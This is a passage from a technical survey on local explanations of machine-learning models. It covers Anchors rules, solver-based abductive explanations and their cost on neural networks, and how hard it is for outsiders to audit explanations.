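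Anchors therefore keeps only the ten most precise rules in each round and extends each by one more feature. With 1,000 features, that still leaves up to 10,000 candidates per round. Anchors compares them with a multi-armed bandit method, which tries to find the best option with as few samples as possible. The simplest version looks for a single best rule. It repeatedly samples the rule with the highest estimated precision and, among the other rules, the one with the highest upper confidence limit, so clearly bad candidates get few samples. It stops when the second rule's upper limit is at most 0.1 above the first rule's lower limit.

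Anchors returns the rule with the widest coverage among those that reach the precision target. Adding a condition never widens coverage, so Anchors drops any candidate that covers no more than the best rule found so far. In the running example, f = 2·x1 + x2·x3·x4 with acceptance at 1, the input is all ones and the features are independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the first round, "x1 = 1" has precision 1 and the other three conditions each have precision 5/8. All four have coverage 1/2. Every longer rule covers at most 1/4 of inputs, so the search stops with "x1 = 1".

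According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the software's default version for text looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the widest coverage, because shorter rules tend to cover more. *MAnchors* saves time by storing rules and adapting them to new inputs.

The search can also produce rules that are much too long when many features must act together. Suppose a model with 100 binary features accepts an input only if 20 particular features are all 1, and the input being explained is all ones. Fixing one of the 20 raises the share of accepted inputs from about one in a million to two in a million, a difference too small to detect with any realistic sample. Anchors then adds features almost at random until it happens to fix about 17 of the 20, which takes about 80 features on average. The final rule is precise, but about four times as long as necessary.

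*A Sea of Words* (2022) proved that Anchors can leave out an important word if it occurs too often in the text. Suppose a model predicts "positive" whenever "good" appears, and the sampling removes each word with probability 1/2. If a review contains "good" five times, at least one copy survives with probability 31/32. The empty rule then has a precision of 0.97 and meets the precision threshold, so the explanation does not mention "good".

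### Checking the rules against the model

Sampling estimates how often a rule holds on the sampled distribution. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) checks whether the rule always holds. It translates boosted-tree models into logical constraints, then uses a solver to search for an input that satisfies the rule but gets a different prediction.

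In one small example, a model classified a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors explained this with the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins". A toad in the same data set also satisfies this rule, but the model classified it as an amphibian. The solver-based method replaced the rule with "no feathers, no milk, no fins, no legs, a backbone and a tail", which has no exceptions.

The table gives their results for five larger data sets, with 50 trees of depth 3 per class. The minimal rules are abductive explanations, and the last column gives the length of the shortest one.

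| Data set | Features (d) | Anchors rules with a counterexample | Mean length, Anchors | Mean length, minimal | Mean length, shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 9 | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Compas | 11 | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Adult | 12 | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Recidivism | 15 | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| German credit | 21 | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 | 6.3 |

A single counterexample is enough to count against a rule in these percentages. Anchors aims for a precision of 0.95, not 1, so it may still have met its target, but a user should almost never read its rules as guarantees.

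The number of exceptions matters more. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues estimated it in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, using a program that counts the solutions of a logical formula. The formula represents a small neural network whose weights and activations are all 1 or −1, so two counts give a rule's precision.

Anchors reported an average precision of about 0.99 for 300 inputs from each of three data sets. The precision found by counting was lower by an average of 0.34 for Adult, 0.25 for Recidivism and 0.13 for Lending. Counting only inputs that differed from the original in at most half of the remaining features reduced the gaps to 0.20, 0.21 and 0.08.

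These gaps are less damning than they look, because the two figures refer to different distributions. The counting program gives equal weight to every combination of feature values, including combinations that no real person has, whereas Anchors draws from the data. When Ribeiro and colleagues tested their rules on held-out rows from the same three data sets, the average precision was between 93 and 99.7 per cent, depending on the data and the model. Their models were different, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that, for people like those in the data, Anchors is about as precise as reported, and that it is much less precise for unusual combinations.

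### Freeing one feature at a time

A method that can inspect the model can find a rule without exceptions directly. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, use a deletion algorithm:

1. Hold every feature at its actual value.
2. Free one feature, and ask a solver whether any values of the free features would change the prediction.
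3. If so, hold the feature again. If not, leave it free.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every feature has had one turn.

The two-feature tree from the section on misleading Shapley values outputs 1 whenever x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, it outputs −1/2 or 3/2, depending on x2. For the input (1, 1), the algorithm first frees feature 1. The solver finds that x1 = 0 changes the output to 3/2, so the algorithm fixes feature 1 again. The algorithm then frees feature 2, and the solver proves that the output stays at 1. The result is {1}, the only abductive explanation.

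When there are several abductive explanations, the order of the features determines which one the algorithm finds. In the running example with acceptance at 1, starting with feature 1 gives {2, 3, 4}, because those three are enough without it. Starting with feature 4 and working backwards gives {1}. On images of handwritten digits, Ignatiev and colleagues found that freeing pixels from the top left corner downwards left an explanation made up of pixels at the bottom of the image. This explanation was logically correct but gave little idea of why the model had recognised the digit.

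The algorithm needs to test each feature only once, because freeing more features never makes it harder to change the prediction. It therefore makes exactly d solver calls, or 784 for a 28-by-28-pixel image of a digit. This number is modest, so the running time depends mostly on how long each call takes. For a decision tree, the solver only has to check that the held features block every path to a leaf with a different prediction. For a neural network, each call requires solving an NP-complete problem.

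Finding the shortest rule is even harder and can take exponentially many solver calls. At each step, the method in *Abduction-Based Explanations* finds the smallest set of features that would rule out every counterexample collected so far, then uses the solver to check whether that set is sufficient. If it is not, the solver returns a new counterexample.

### Sizes and solving times

Boosted trees of moderate size are usually quick to analyze. On the five data sets in the table, checking an Anchors rule took between 0.05 and 1.3 seconds on average, and repairing it into a minimal rule took between 0.1 and 8 seconds. Finding the shortest rule took about a minute on the German credit data and less than two seconds on the others.

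Neural networks are much harder. *Abduction-Based Explanations* tested networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons on 12 data sets with 9 to 32 features. On average, the faster solver found a minimal explanation in less than a second, but the explanation contained 60.5 per cent of the features.

The same paper trained networks of this size to tell two handwritten digits apart. A minimal explanation took about 53 seconds to compute and contained 64 per cent of the 784 pixels, or about 500. No run found the shortest explanation within an hour. Both the size of the explanations and the solving time are discouraging, because these networks are thousands of times smaller than a typical image classifier.

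### Guarantees that hold only near the input

These sets are so large partly because the free pixels can take any value, so the solver can create images unlike any real digit. Most recent work therefore proves sufficiency only within a stated distance of the input, where each free feature can change by at most ε.

The choice of ε changes the explanation. Suppose each feature in the running example can take any value from 0 to 1, acceptance is at 1, and the input is all ones.

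| Largest change to a free feature (ε) | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | the empty set |
| 0.6 | {1}, {2, 3}, {2, 4}, {3, 4} |
| 1 | {1}, {2, 3, 4} |

At ε = 0.5, the output never falls below 1.125, so the model accepts every allowed input and there is nothing to explain. At ε = 0.6, fixing any two of features 2, 3 and 4 is enough to guarantee the prediction, but this is no longer true once ε exceeds 2/3. A feature outside the set may therefore still matter when changes are larger. The proof only shows that changes of up to ε to the free features, even in combination, cannot alter the prediction.

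Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, tested whether the feature sets from Anchors were sufficient in this weaker sense. On 100 images from each of three data sets, the chosen features were sufficient for 25 per cent of handwritten digits, 17 per cent of traffic signs and 3 per cent of the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10. Anchors took about a second or less per image, which gives users who need speed a reason to accept the lack of proof.

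### Smaller networks and larger batches

Bassan and colleagues' main contribution is making each solver call easier. They merge neurons that behave alike to get a smaller network, whose output is a range that always contains the original network's output. If the predicted class wins throughout the range, it must also win in the original network, so a set of features that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original.

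In a simplified example, a network with three inputs predicts class 2. With features 2 and 3 held fixed, the merged network gives class 1 a score between 12 and 28 and class 2 a score between 31 and 59. The ranges do not overlap, which proves that the two features are sufficient. With only feature 3 held fixed, the ranges overlap (4 to 28 and 17 to 59), so the test is inconclusive. The method then splits some of the merged neurons. The ranges become narrower (8 to 22 and 37 to 55) and no longer overlap, which proves that feature 3 is sufficient by itself.

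An inconclusive test can also mean that the set is insufficient, so before splitting any neurons, the method looks for a counterexample in the merged network and runs it through the original. If the original's prediction changes too, the feature has to stay in the explanation.

This cut the average time per image from 208 to 122 seconds for digits, from 31 to 20 minutes for CIFAR-10, and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours for traffic signs. Given enough time, both approaches reach the same explanation, but the new one produces smaller explanations when time is limited. After 100 seconds, its explanations of digits averaged 204 pixels, compared with 409 for the standard approach. Stopping early is safe because the set of pixels is sufficient at every stage, even if it is not yet minimal.

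Another approach is to free many features with one test. Testing each feature separately, with the others fixed, does not show that they can be freed together. In the running example with acceptance at 1, either feature 1 or feature 2 can be freed alone, but freeing both allows the model to reject. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) tests a batch of features together, using linear bounds on the network's outputs. For each alternative class, it adds up the most that each freed feature could raise that class's score relative to the predicted class's score. If no total is large enough for another class to overtake the predicted one, the whole batch can be freed safely. FAME picks the features with the smallest contributions first, then recomputes the bounds and tries to free more.

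The next table compares FAME with VeriX+, the best earlier method, with both run on a laptop. It gives the average number of features in an explanation, followed by the time in seconds. Pixels could change by at most 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs. The last column gives the results of running FAME first and then using VeriX+ to make the set of features minimal.

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
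|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280, 13.9 | 225, 8.8 | 224, 13.7 |
| Digits, convolutional | 160, 56.7 | 122, 5.6 | 114, 33.8 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313, 56.2 | 333, 5.3 | 333, 9.3 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338, 185.0 | 322, 7.4 | 322, 138.1 |

FAME was faster on every network, by a factor of 25 on the last one. Its explanations were smaller on three of the four networks and 6 per cent larger on the other. These size differences would matter little to a reader, since an explanation with 322 features is hardly easier to read than one with 338.

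Boumazouza and colleagues also explained predictions of ResNet-2B, a small residual network for CIFAR-10 from a competition for verification software. To their knowledge, these are the first formal explanations for a network this complex. The bounds become looser as networks get deeper, so more features stay in the explanation only because the method cannot prove they are safe to free. ResNet-2B is tiny compared with a modern language model, and these results give no reason to expect proofs at that scale soon.

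### Accepting a small chance of error

A rule can be much shorter if it only has to hold with high probability. Exact precision is hard to compute because it requires counting inputs, but sampling estimates it well. The deletion algorithm is no longer reliable, because fixing an extra feature can lower the precision.

The earlier majority-vote model accepts if at least two of its three binary features are 1. For the input (1, 1, 0), with all inputs equally likely and a precision target of 0.7, the algorithm tries to free each feature in turn. Freeing feature 1 or feature 2 would lower the precision to 1/2, so both stay fixed. The algorithm then frees feature 3, which leaves {1, 2} with precision 1. But {1} alone would also have met the target, with a precision of 3/4. Feature 2 was needed only while feature 3 was fixed, because feature 3's value of 0 counts against acceptance.

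This makes short rules hard to find even for simple models. For a decision tree, the deletion algorithm quickly finds a minimal set that guarantees the prediction. But in 2022, Marcelo Arenas and co-authors proved that no fast algorithm can always find a minimal set for a probability target below 1, unless P = NP. Stephan Wäldchen and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for logical circuits in general, even approximating the size of the smallest such set reasonably well is NP-hard. This remains true if the algorithm can ignore differences in precision too small for sampling to detect, so the difficulty is in finding the set rather than in measuring its precision.

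These results concern the worst case for any single input. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, avoid them by asking for good explanations of most inputs instead of all. Their algorithm uses the model only by running it. It is based on a decision tree that splits first on the most influential feature, roughly the one that most often changes the prediction when flipped. The full tree could be far too large to build, so the algorithm computes only the path the input would follow, and the features on that path are the explanation.

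In the running example with acceptance at 1, flipping feature 1 changes the decision for 7/8 of inputs, while flipping any other feature changes it for 1/8, so the tree splits on feature 1. The path for the all-ones input ends there because the model always accepts when x1 = 1.

The guarantee assumes binary features and equally likely inputs. If the model's predictions typically have short sufficient sets, the algorithm returns a short and precise set for most inputs, but not necessarily for all of them. The length of the set and the number of model runs grow polynomially, though they can still be large. If a model accepts only when 20 particular features are all 1, a tree that always rejects is right for all but about one input in a million. The algorithm would probably return an empty set for the all-ones input, which is the one that needs explaining.

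### What a guarantee costs

Some predictions have no short rule that guarantees them, however good the search is. Suppose a model with an odd number of binary features accepts when more than half are 1, and the input is all ones. A rule that guarantees acceptance must fix more than half of the features, since otherwise the rest could all be 0 and the model would reject. If the features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, a rule that fixes k of them covers a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of inputs.

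| Features (d) | Conditions for precision 1 | Coverage | Conditions for precision 0.95 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 51 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 16 | 1 in 65,536 |
| 1,001 | 501 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵¹ | 51 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

With 1,001 features, accepting a 5 per cent error rate cuts the rule to a tenth of its length, but even the shorter rule would almost never apply to another input. An attribution describes this model far better because it gives every feature the same score.

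Real features are rarely balanced or independent, so real rules can cover more. A condition that most people satisfy, such as having no capital gains, reduces coverage only slightly. Even so, the rules that Ribeiro and colleagues found covered between 1.1 and 28.6 per cent of held-out rows on average, in data with at most 15 features.

Rules also get longer near a decision boundary. In one example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model gave a person a 57 per cent chance of earning over $50,000, and the rule needed nine of a possible 12 conditions. They concede that a LIME explanation may be more useful in such cases.

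Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) defined precision in *Nothing Else Matters* as how accurately people predict a model's behaviour, and coverage as how often people think they can predict it. Their later study of Anchors measured both with 26 students, who could answer "I don't know". After one explanation of the census model, students given an Anchors rule predicted the model's output for 43 per cent of new cases, and all their predictions were correct. Students given a LIME explanation predicted it for 89 per cent, and 68 per cent of their predictions were correct.

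The advantage did not hold in every case. On the recidivism data, users who had seen one explanation of either kind were right about 98 per cent of the time, and LIME users answered more than twice as often as the other users. After a second explanation of the census model, LIME users were slightly more accurate, at 90 per cent compared with 87. The study is small, but it supports the idea that stating clearly when an explanation applies can stop people from overusing it.

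Two proved rules with different predictions can never apply to the same input within the region that both proofs cover, whereas two Anchors rules can, even if their estimated precision is high. When a tree ensemble's decision depends on a handful of features, a proved rule is short and takes seconds to find, so there is little reason to use an estimate instead. For an image or a long text, the proved rule may have hundreds of conditions, and a short rule with a measured precision on a stated distribution will usually be more informative.

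## Whether an outsider can check a local explanation

The proofs in the previous section require access to the model's parameters. A rejected job applicant usually gets only the decision and an explanation, and the company could manipulate its explanations to make itself look fair. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* whether applicants, or an organisation acting for them, could detect bad explanations by pooling the decisions and explanations they received.

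### What the auditor measures

In this framework, a local explanation is a region around the input plus a simple classifier that should match the model there. For Anchors, the region contains every input that satisfies the rule, and the classifier gives them all the same answer. For LIME and gradient methods, the classifier is linear and the region is a neighbourhood, usually of unstated size.

The auditor has a random sample of n data points, with the model's prediction and the explanation for each, and cannot run the model on anything else. Three quantities matter:

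- The local loss of an explanation is the share of the data in its region on which the simple classifier and the model disagree. For a rule, this is 1 minus its precision.
- The explainability loss is the share of inputs whose explanations have a local loss of at least γ, a threshold that the auditor chooses.
- The locality, λ, is the smallest share of the data that any explanation's region contains. For rules, this is the lowest coverage.

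The auditor needs to estimate the explainability loss. A low loss is necessary for trust but not sufficient. If a region contains only the input, its local loss is zero, but the explanation gives no information beyond the prediction.

### How many data points are enough

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give a simple procedure that works for any explainer of this kind:

1. Set aside some of the data points, whose explanations the auditor will check.
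2. For each of these explanations, find the remaining data points that fall in its region.
3. If there are enough of them, calculate the share on which the model and the simple classifier disagree.
4. Report the fraction of the checked explanations for which this share exceeds γ.

Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of points that guarantees an accurate answer is of order

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_2^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\varepsilon_1^2}$$

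ε₂ is the permitted error in the reported fraction, and a local loss within ε₁ of γ can count as either above or below γ. The first term accounts for the explanations to check, and the second ensures that each region contains enough points. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality for both.

Suppose the model has 30 independent features, each spread uniformly over its range, and a region spans half the range of every feature. The region contains 2⁻³⁰ of the data, or about one point in a billion. With a million applicants, about 999 in 1,000 would find nobody else in their region.

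The table applies the constants from the proof to regions that restrict different numbers of features to half their range. The threshold γ is 0.1, and local losses between 0.05 and 0.15 can be counted as either above or below it. The reported fraction must be accurate to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence.

| Features restricted | Share of data in region | Sufficient data points |
|---|---|---|
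| 3 | 1 in 8 | 460,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 42 million |
| 20 | 1 in 1 million | 43 billion |
| 30 | 1 in 1 billion | 44 trillion |

The last figure is over 5,000 times the number of people alive. But the bound does not include the total number of features, d, so a rule with three such conditions is as easy to audit in a model with 1,000 features as in a model with ten. Auditing becomes difficult when a region restricts every feature. To contain 1 per cent of the data, such a region would have to span 86 per cent of each feature's range with 30 features and 99.5 per cent with 1,000, so it would hardly be local.

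### Why a cleverer auditor would not help much

These figures are only sufficient, so a better procedure might need far less data. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore also proved a lower bound. For any auditor and almost any continuous data distribution, there is a model and an explainer for which the auditor's estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if

$$n\le\frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{1-c_1\varepsilon}}$$

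where ε is the larger of ε₁ and ε₂, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. The theorem requires both tolerances to be below 1/48, and the proof also assumes that λ is less than ε₂². For small tolerances, the required number of points is therefore nearly proportional to 1/λ, as in the upper bound.

In the proof, the explainer does not use the model. It divides the space into boxes that each contain a share of about λ and gives every box the explanation "the model accepts here". The proof then constructs two families of models that have different explainability losses but look the same to the auditor.

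In a simplified example, suppose γ is 0.2. In model A, half of the boxes have a local loss of 0.1 and half have 0.5, so the explainability loss is 1/2. In model B, every box has a local loss of 0.3, so the explainability loss is 1. If each box contains at most one data point, that point contradicts its explanation with probability 0.3 under either model, so the auditor cannot tell A from B.

Two points in the same box would help the auditor tell the models apart, because both points contradict the explanation with probability 0.13 under model A and 0.09 under model B. Even if few boxes contain two points, the auditor could combine their evidence. The full proof rules this out by mixing more levels of local loss, chosen so that the two models have the same average loss, the same average squared loss and the same averages for several higher powers. The auditor then learns nothing from a box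 until it contains a number of points that grows in proportion to 1/ε.

The two bounds are still far apart in absolute terms. For the 30-feature region and tolerances of 0.01, the constants in the proofs give a lower bound of about 8 million points and an upper bound above 10¹⁷. The lower bound is also for the worst case, so some explainers with small regions may be easier to audit.

### How small the regions are

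Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show that an explanation can be forced to cover a tiny region in order to be accurate. In their example, the data lie on three concentric spheres, and the model rejects inputs on the middle sphere and accepts the rest. For an input on the outer sphere, they prove that any explanation consisting of a ball and a linear classifier either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 30 features, that is about one point in 70 trillion.

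The example is contrived. With 30 features, the radii of neighbouring spheres differ by less than a millionth, so the model has to change its decision over tiny distances, which few useful models of tabular data would do.

Images are a more realistic case. A saliency map marks the pixels that influenced a prediction. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg point out that each map is specific to one image, so the linear classifier it implies would probably fail on almost any other natural image. The regions that Anchors gives for images consist mostly of unrealistic composites of two pictures, so they contain almost no real images. In contrast, Anchors rules for small tables typically cover at least 1 per cent of the rows, which makes an audit feasible.

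### Explanations that recur

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, had already studied an auditor with the same limited access, but for explanations that many inputs share. They measure consistency and sufficiency. Consistency is how often inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction. Sufficiency is how often inputs get the same prediction when the same explanation applies to them. For Anchors, sufficiency is the average precision.

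Here the sufficient number of data points grows with the number of distinct explanations. In one experiment, decision trees served as both model and explanation, so the true scores were 1. For a tree with 2,048 leaves, the estimate reached 0.9 only after 4,300 data points. If the data were spread evenly across the leaves, each leaf would contain 1/2,048 of the data, so having many explanations causes much the same difficulty as having small regions.

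The method fails if explanations never repeat. An explainer that highlights every word of a film review has a true consistency and sufficiency of 1, but the estimates were 0 because no two reviews were the same. Dasgupta and colleagues proved that no other estimator can solve this in general. They describe two explainers that give identical explanations on any finite sample, but one has true scores of 1 and the other 0.5.

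### Shapley values

The bounds of Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg don't cover Shapley values, which come with neither a region nor a local classifier. Shapley values can be tested for consistency, but SHAP passes automatically, as would wrong scores with the right total. In both cases the scores add up to the output minus a constant, so two inputs with the same scores must have the same output.

Estimating consistency is also difficult, because exact scores rarely repeat. On census data, the estimate for SHAP was 0.02, although the true value is 1. Rounding the scores coarsely raised the estimate to 0.95. But on a chess data set, Dasgupta and colleagues tried five ways of simplifying the scores, and none produced an estimate above 0.35.

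Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove a more general negative result in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*. They call an explanation informative if it rules out a previously possible pattern of predictions on a random sample. Exact SHAP scores under marginal removal are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth with continuous features. The scores depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for points that share at least one exact feature value with the input. Other people's rows almost never share such a value, so a deep enough tree can match any predictions for those rows and still produce the reported scores.

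Therefore, if some tree with the same prediction for the input could have produced such scores, an auditor who knows only that the model is a tree cannot prove them false, however many predictions the auditor sees. Pooling many people's explanations does not help either.

The same theorem applies to rules with a precision between 0 and 1, which shows how strict the definition is. Suppose a company reports a precision of 0.95, but the model contradicts the rule on all 100 random data points in the rule's region. The report counts as possible under the definition, because a deep tree could behave like this and have a precision of 0.95. But the probability of such a sample at that precision is about 10⁻¹³⁰, so any statistical auditor would reject the report.

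Günther and colleagues suggest publishing a limit on the model's complexity with each explanation, since SHAP scores become informative if the tree's depth has a known limit. That may not help much in practice, because their proof needs a sample about as large as the maximum number of leaves, which is over a million for a tree of depth 20.

### What access to the model changes

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that the only solution is an independent auditor with more access to the model. They note that the European Union's AI Act can require explanations, and argue that such explanations are useless if nobody can verify them. According to Günther and colleagues, what the Act and the EU's data protection regulation require of explanations is still debated.

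The lower bound doesn't apply to an auditor who can run the model on chosen inputs, because the auditor can sample a region directly instead of waiting for data to fall in it. Several hundred random inputs from the region are enough to estimate one explanation's local loss well, however small λ is, just as they are for a rule's precision. The auditor can also recompute Shapley values, given the same background data.

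The inputs have to be realistic, however. *Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) studies how to estimate the average prediction in the region around each input, a problem that includes auditing rules. Its lower bound on the data required grows with the number of inputs whose regions each contain both classes and none of the other inputs counted. The bound holds even if the auditor knows the model exactly, because a rule's precision depends on how common different inputs are. If the model accepts one kind of applicant in a region and rejects another, the rule's precision could be 0.9 or 0.5, depending on how many there are of each. Auditors therefore need either data from the region or a good way to generate it.

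Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, avoid relying on the data distribution by finding how far from the input an explanation holds. They apply the explanation to other inputs, for example by multiplying LIME's scores by the new feature values, and look for the widest cube around the original input in which the result stays close enough to the model's output. Their program queries the model at random points in a cube, then tries a larger cube if all the points pass or a smaller one if any fail.

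The guarantee is only probabilistic. If the explanation fails in a fraction p of the cube, Q uniform queries miss every failure with probability at most e^(−pQ). For p = 0.001 and 10,000 queries, this bound is about 0.00005. But if the failures occupy only the corner where 30 features are all in the upper half of their range, the queries will almost certainly miss them. Dhurandhar and colleagues also propose an adaptive version that concentrates queries around the worst points found so far, which helps if the fit worsens gradually towards the failures.

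The method was tested on an artificial function with up to 10,000 features, for which the correct half-width of the cube is 1/d, where d is the number of features. With 1,000 features and 10,000 queries per cube, all three versions gave a half-width between 0.0009 and 0.001. With 100 features and only 100 queries per cube, uniform sampling gave 0.012 instead of 0.01. In 100 dimensions, that makes the cube's volume about 80 million times too large. A certified cube can also be so small that it contains no real person except the one whose prediction it explains.

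Explanations can also help an auditor check the model itself, if the provider is truthful. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) considers an auditor who wants to know whether a linear classifier uses a particular feature, such as a home postcode. The auditor needs only one counterfactual, the closest input that gets the other class. The change from the input to the counterfactual is proportional to the model's weights, so if the postcode stays the same, its weight is zero. Anchors rules can be much less useful, and in the worst case they give the auditor no more information than the predictions alone.

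Cryptography can replace some of that trust. *ExpProof* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that someone carried out a computation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. A provider can use them to prove that a LIME explanation came from its confidential model, and that it used the same model and settings for everyone. The provider could still train a biased model to produce innocuous explanations, and ruling that out would require another proof of how it trained the model. A correct run of LIME also doesn't guarantee a good fit, so an auditor would still need to know the surrogate's fidelity.
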